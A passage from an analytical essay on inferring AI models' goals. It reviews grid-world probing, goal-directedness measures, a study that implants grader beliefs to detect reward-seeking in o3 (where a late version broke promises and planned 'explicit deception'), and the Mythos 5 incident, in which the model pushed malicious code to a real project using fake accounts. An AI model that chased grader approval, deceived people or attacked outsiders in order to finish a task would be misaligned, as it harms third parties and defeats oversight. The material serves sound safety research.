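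The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is much weaker. Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations on a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, then inserted them into one layer at a time. The model's move did not change in any of 456 attempts. It changed when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, but only at the tokens describing the grid or at the last token before the answer. That is close to showing the model a different grid or giving it a different answer, so it reveals little about how the model gets from the grid to its move.

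In a follow-up paper, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the same model was easier to redirect through its written reasoning than through its activations. When they added a sentence to the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that choice every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases. Adding a direction they had associated with a particular move to the model's activations produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. They point out that this result covers only the layers and kinds of edit they tested. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may spread the information over many layers, which would explain why changing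 one layer at a time had no effect.

### Lack of ability or lack of a goal

Arghal and colleagues had also tried hiding parts of the grid until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and retraced its steps, and even the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking headed for known dead ends. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models were failing to pursue the goal or were bad at exploring, so they used grids the model could see in full.

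This is a general problem for behavioural tests, because an agent that wants something but can't get it may behave much like one that doesn't want it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the capabilities it has for a given goal. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

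A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it makes full use of its abilities, however modest they are.

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. To estimate a model's ability, the researchers asked it in a separate task to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of that size when choosing blocks.

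Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, and that one model measures well enough to build 17 cm towers but builds only 16 cm ones. It scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. Another model measures so badly that it could build only 15.8 cm towers. If it does build them that tall, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter than the first model's.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models' ranking by how fully they used their abilities was similar across four tasks, but differed from their ranking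 by performance. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to make full use of its abilities.

Longer conversations don't fully explain why models do worse on the larger tasks. When the researchers took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves.

The correction assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small task. If it doesn't, we underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be very effective at pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as finishing quickly.

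### "In the eye of the beholder"

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They begin with measures based on behaviour, using the example of a mouse in a maze. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. They acknowledge that correcting for ability may deal with such cases.

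Their more serious objection is that we have to specify the goal before we can measure how well the mouse pursues it. It may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in cheese, or an end to its hunger. We can always add another detail to a goal, and they see no general way to tell whether it belongs. The calculation also becomes much harder with two mice. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be trying to mislead the other, whose best response depends on which is true.

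Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't solve these problems, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. A goal may also depend on things outside the agent. For example, a mouse may have learned to look for cheese while representing only something yellow. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well our model of a system fits it, not a property of the system.

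The best reply is that a result can depend on the goal or reference frame we choose without depending on anyone's opinion. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, and reports goal-directedness relative to candidate goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) likewise argues that whether something is an agent depends on a choice of reference frame. A passenger's speed is different relative to the train and to the ground, yet we can be wrong about either. Similarly, once we choose "reach G" as the candidate goal, it is a fact that GPT-OSS-20B takes a shortest route more often on small grids than on large ones.

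We can also test some finer distinctions. If we replace the cheese with yellow wax, a mouse that wants cheese may lose interest after a sniff, while one that wants something yellow will not. We can rule out the alternatives that matter for a particular decision, though never all of them. The experiment with 1,000 networks doesn't count against this, because its probe had to find a common pattern in the weights of separately trained networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues only needed one that held within a single model's activity. It does suggest that a probe trained on one model may be useless on another.

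Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. That would help us predict behaviour, but we couldn't use the simulation to distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour in it.

### When both beliefs and goals are unknown

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a difficulty in interpreting behaviour that affects language models more than mice. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. With animals, we can usually assume that they want to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer their beliefs from what they do. If a dog waits until its owner has left the room before approaching the food on the table, we can assume that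 it wants the food and infer that it thinks its owner would stop it.

We often don't know what a language model believes or what it wants, if it wants anything. Its apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt, and it may respond to a description of a situation by role-playing. In an ordinary conversation it only makes statements, so we can't check what it says against what it does. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents acting in an environment may be easier to interpret.

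The grid world has that advantage, but Okcu and colleagues still had to estimate the model's beliefs with probes and its values with inverse reinforcement learning. They then calculated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move according to both estimates. This loss was about 43% smaller after reasoning than when the model had to answer immediately, even though the probes located the agent less precisely. But in new cases, the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning. When a move seems to go against the model's values, the error may be in the estimate of those values.

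The useless key raises the same question. When GPT-OSS-20B took a detour to get it, the model may have been aiming only for the goal and mistakenly believed that it needed the key, since the prompt explained that keys open doors. Or it may have known that there was no door and been drawn to the key anyway. We could add a line to the prompt saying that the grid has no door and the key does nothing. If the model then ignored the key, a mistaken belief would be the more likely explanation. If it still fetched the key, we would have to check whether it had understood the new line, perhaps by asking it. Even a correct answer wouldn't be conclusive, because Okcu and colleagues found three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

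## A model taught what its grader wants: experiments that separate purposes

In the grid world, the researchers knew the best moves, so they could see when the model made a wrong one. It is harder to identify a model's purpose when everything it does looks right. Developers teach language models to program partly by reinforcement learning, with a grader (usually a program that tests the code) scoring each attempt. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model trying to help the user and a model trying to score well with the grader will write the same code. As with the robot in the corridor, watching more of the same behaviour won't show which purpose the model has.

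Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated these purposes by changing what models believed about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. A model that has only learned habits that score well isn't reward-seeking in this sense. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive points in one training run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so these versions may behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released.

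### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers trained the models further on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and academic papers that treated the grader's tastes as established fact. The documents described what somebody wanted but never how an AI system had responded, because a model might copy the response. The researchers could have stated the grader's tastes in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe such a statement, or may take it for a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

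Suppose the model learns from the documents that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, to for-loops, which do the same job in several lines. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It learned that a fictional EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

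The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used comprehensions than the second. If the first used them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences might produce the opposite figures, for a gap of −50. A model that favoured comprehensions regardless of who preferred them would use them equally often in both copies, for a gap of 0.

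The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, covers three style choices of this kind, none of which has a correct answer, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least. With three styles, six pairings and two directions, the researchers needed 36 retrained copies of each version of o3.

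### Whom the model sided with

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions of o3, whichever party the researchers set against the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller on two other sets, and uncertain or slightly negative for some pairings.

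The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish its coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
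|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

With the first belief, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high as with the second for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late version. The pattern was similar when finishing the task meant falsifying a report. Both tests set the grader against the leadership, so they show the late version following the grader over its developer, but not whether it would do the same over a user.

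In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and planned to make the promise but use the tool anyway, which it called "explicit deception".

A model that keeps its promise may know both that the leadership wants honesty and that the grader rewards it, but act for only one of these reasons, like Davidson's man who exercises only to please his doctor. If the model breaks the promise once it believes that only the leadership wants honesty, the grader's approval had probably kept it honest.

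### Checking the measure

To test whether the gap shows whom a model is trying to please, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, each version's gap always favoured the party that version had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

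They think that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's bias towards the grader. If so, the method worked even though the training failed. But we would see the same result if something in the documents made the grader more persuasive than users. That would make it hard to tell whether a single model favours its grader. It matters less when comparing versions of o3, because the same documents can't by themselves explain why the gap grew.

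Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by altering the tests. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected GPT-OSS-120B more strongly.

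Later versions of o3 might have remembered the invented documents better. The small changes in the gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because better memory would widen a gap only if the model already favoured one side. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the growth.

The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Retraining a model on invented documents may also change more than its beliefs. If another model showed no gap, we wouldn't know whether it was indifferent to its grader or the documents hadn't affected it. More advanced models might notice that somebody had implanted the beliefs and hide their preferences.

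### Why please the grader?

The documents gave the models some reason to respect the grader's taste. One said that graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise, so a model might copy the grader's style because it thought the grader was a good judge of code. That could explain some of the results on style, but it is much less likely to explain why a model would break a promise.

A model that is clearly trying to please its grader may value approval for its own sake, or it may want approval so that its developers don't change it. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives close to reward-seeking may be just as plausible. To tell the first two motives apart, we could teach a model that its scores no longer affect its training. A model that wanted only to protect itself from change would have no reason to please the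 grader, while one that valued approval for its own sake would keep trying to please it.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers use more reinforcement learning. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied reinforcement learning favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

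Suppose a model trains on 10,000 tasks, divided evenly by kind. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward up to 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, but at most ten times if there are a thousand. Working out what the grader wants may earn a reward on all 10,000 tasks in either case. Similarly, in a toy mathematical model in the blog post *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking that is rare at first can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

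This would be awkward for developers, because adding variety is the standard way to stop models from learning narrow tricks. The o3 experiment followed a single run, so it doesn't test the prediction. A direct test would train two copies of a model for the same length of time, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, and compare their gaps.

### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice, and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 did things outside the exercise that affected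 real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reported that a human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model decided that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was "genuinely real". It still treated the developers as part of the test. AISI was at first unsure how far the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

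If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer only because it mistook a real person for a character, its purpose was to win the game AISI had set. But if it would also have attacked someone it knew was real, the mistake doesn't explain the attack.

### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation. They started when the model was about to submit its code, and gave it a summary of its work so far. They added to the summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

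With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 are also informative. Evidence that the attack would hurt somebody made no difference, while an instruction usually did. We would expect this from a model that is trying to finish its task and respects limits mainly when somebody states them. A model that wanted to hurt the maintainer would have had no obvious reason to stop.

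The researchers also tested eight models on 100 invented exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the other runs, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, tried in 1% of runs. In the rest, it mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion it needed influenced how it weighed the evidence. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave more bad arguments than any other model they compared, and all the bad arguments they recorded were for the maintainer being simulated. For example, it often cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers use one. It also argued that the maintainer couldn't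 be a real outsider because a responsible exercise would never involve attacking one, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say this is hard to analyse and they know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

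Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This fairly describes making fake accounts but doesn't explain what the accounts were for. Whether the description is fair depends partly on what the model believed, since deceiving a character in a game is hardly dishonest. Anthropic came closer to naming a purpose a month earlier, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four other cases. It judged that Claude models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

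Newer Anthropic models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models realising they were being evaluated. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

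A model might leave the maintainer alone because it suspects a test or because it wants to avoid hurting anybody, and its behaviour would look the same either way. Højmark and colleagues' method might distinguish these purposes. We could teach one copy of a newer model that graders of such exercises reward restraint, and teach another that graders reward getting the flag by any means but its developers want restraint. If both copies left outsiders alone, their restraint would probably not depend on pleasing a grader.

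### Does the model's account give its reason?

If we had asked Mythos 5 Anscombe's question "Why?", it might have answered that it was trying to get the flag by deceiving a character the organisers had put there to be deceived. The replays support the first part of this answer, but the second is doubtful because the model also attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that the maintainer was real.

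One could defend the model's account by arguing that its beliefs vary with what it is doing. It may have believed the maintainer was a character while attacking and a real person while answering questions. In some replays it did write that the maintainer was simulated. This was correct, since the replay was itself a simulation, but it contradicted clear statements in the information the model had been given.

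This defence may be correct about what the model believed, but it doesn't show that the belief was an independent reason for the attack. As it continued with the task, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. If it held the belief because doing so allowed it to continue, its drive to finish the task explains both the belief and the attack. In many runs there was no such belief to cite. Depending on the model, possible harm to real people came up in the written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which the model attacked.

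Other evidence from 2026 suggests that models leave important things out of their written reasoning. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite two results from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that it was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. This shows only that the information was present. When researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's activity away from its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its scores fell, which is evidence that the model used that information.

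Written reasoning is still useful as evidence. Okcu and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's moves by adding a sentence to its reasoning, so a model's written reasoning can influence its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on written reasoning and say it was crucial to understanding the incident. We can check such reasoning by changing the facts it mentions and seeing whether the model acts differently. Accepting it without such checks is risky. In one of the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the company's monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

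### Serving the task and acting rightly

If Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task, that explains why it made the fake accounts, which were a way to get its code accepted and, it seems to have thought, to reach the flag. It doesn't follow that the model was right to make them.

Even a successful attack would probably have brought Mythos 5 no closer to the flag, because the maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. Like Othello, the model acted on a false assumption.

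If a computer in the simulated network had run the project's code, the attack would have worked and served the task well. The task was worthwhile, since AISI was trying to find out what advanced models can do. But attacking the maintainer would still have been wrong, because it would have harmed a stranger who hadn't agreed to take part. We could justify the delivery robot's left turn by showing that it was a good way to achieve a worthwhile purpose, but only because turning left didn't wrong anybody.

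A utility function that fitted the replays would put a high value on getting the flag and very little weight on harming the maintainer. Attacking could then easily have the highest expected utility. The calculation would be correct, and the fault would be in the low weight on harm, which is an input to the calculation. Similarly, the late version of o3 chose well if its purpose was a high score, but it still broke a promise.

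Ignorance can excuse people who do wrong. We wouldn't blame a nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug because somebody had mislabelled the bottle. But ignorance would be a poor excuse for a nurse who had read 16 notes saying the label was wrong and dismissed each one for a bad reason.

It isn't clear that blaming a language model makes sense, but its developers and testers can be responsible for what it does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Knowing a model's purpose helps developers and testers decide what to change. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked information, AISI could have prevented the attack by telling it who was real, but the replays suggest that this would not have been enough. AISI has since tightened the security and monitoring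 of its tests, which can prevent harm whatever a model's purpose is. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, and only the developers can change that training.
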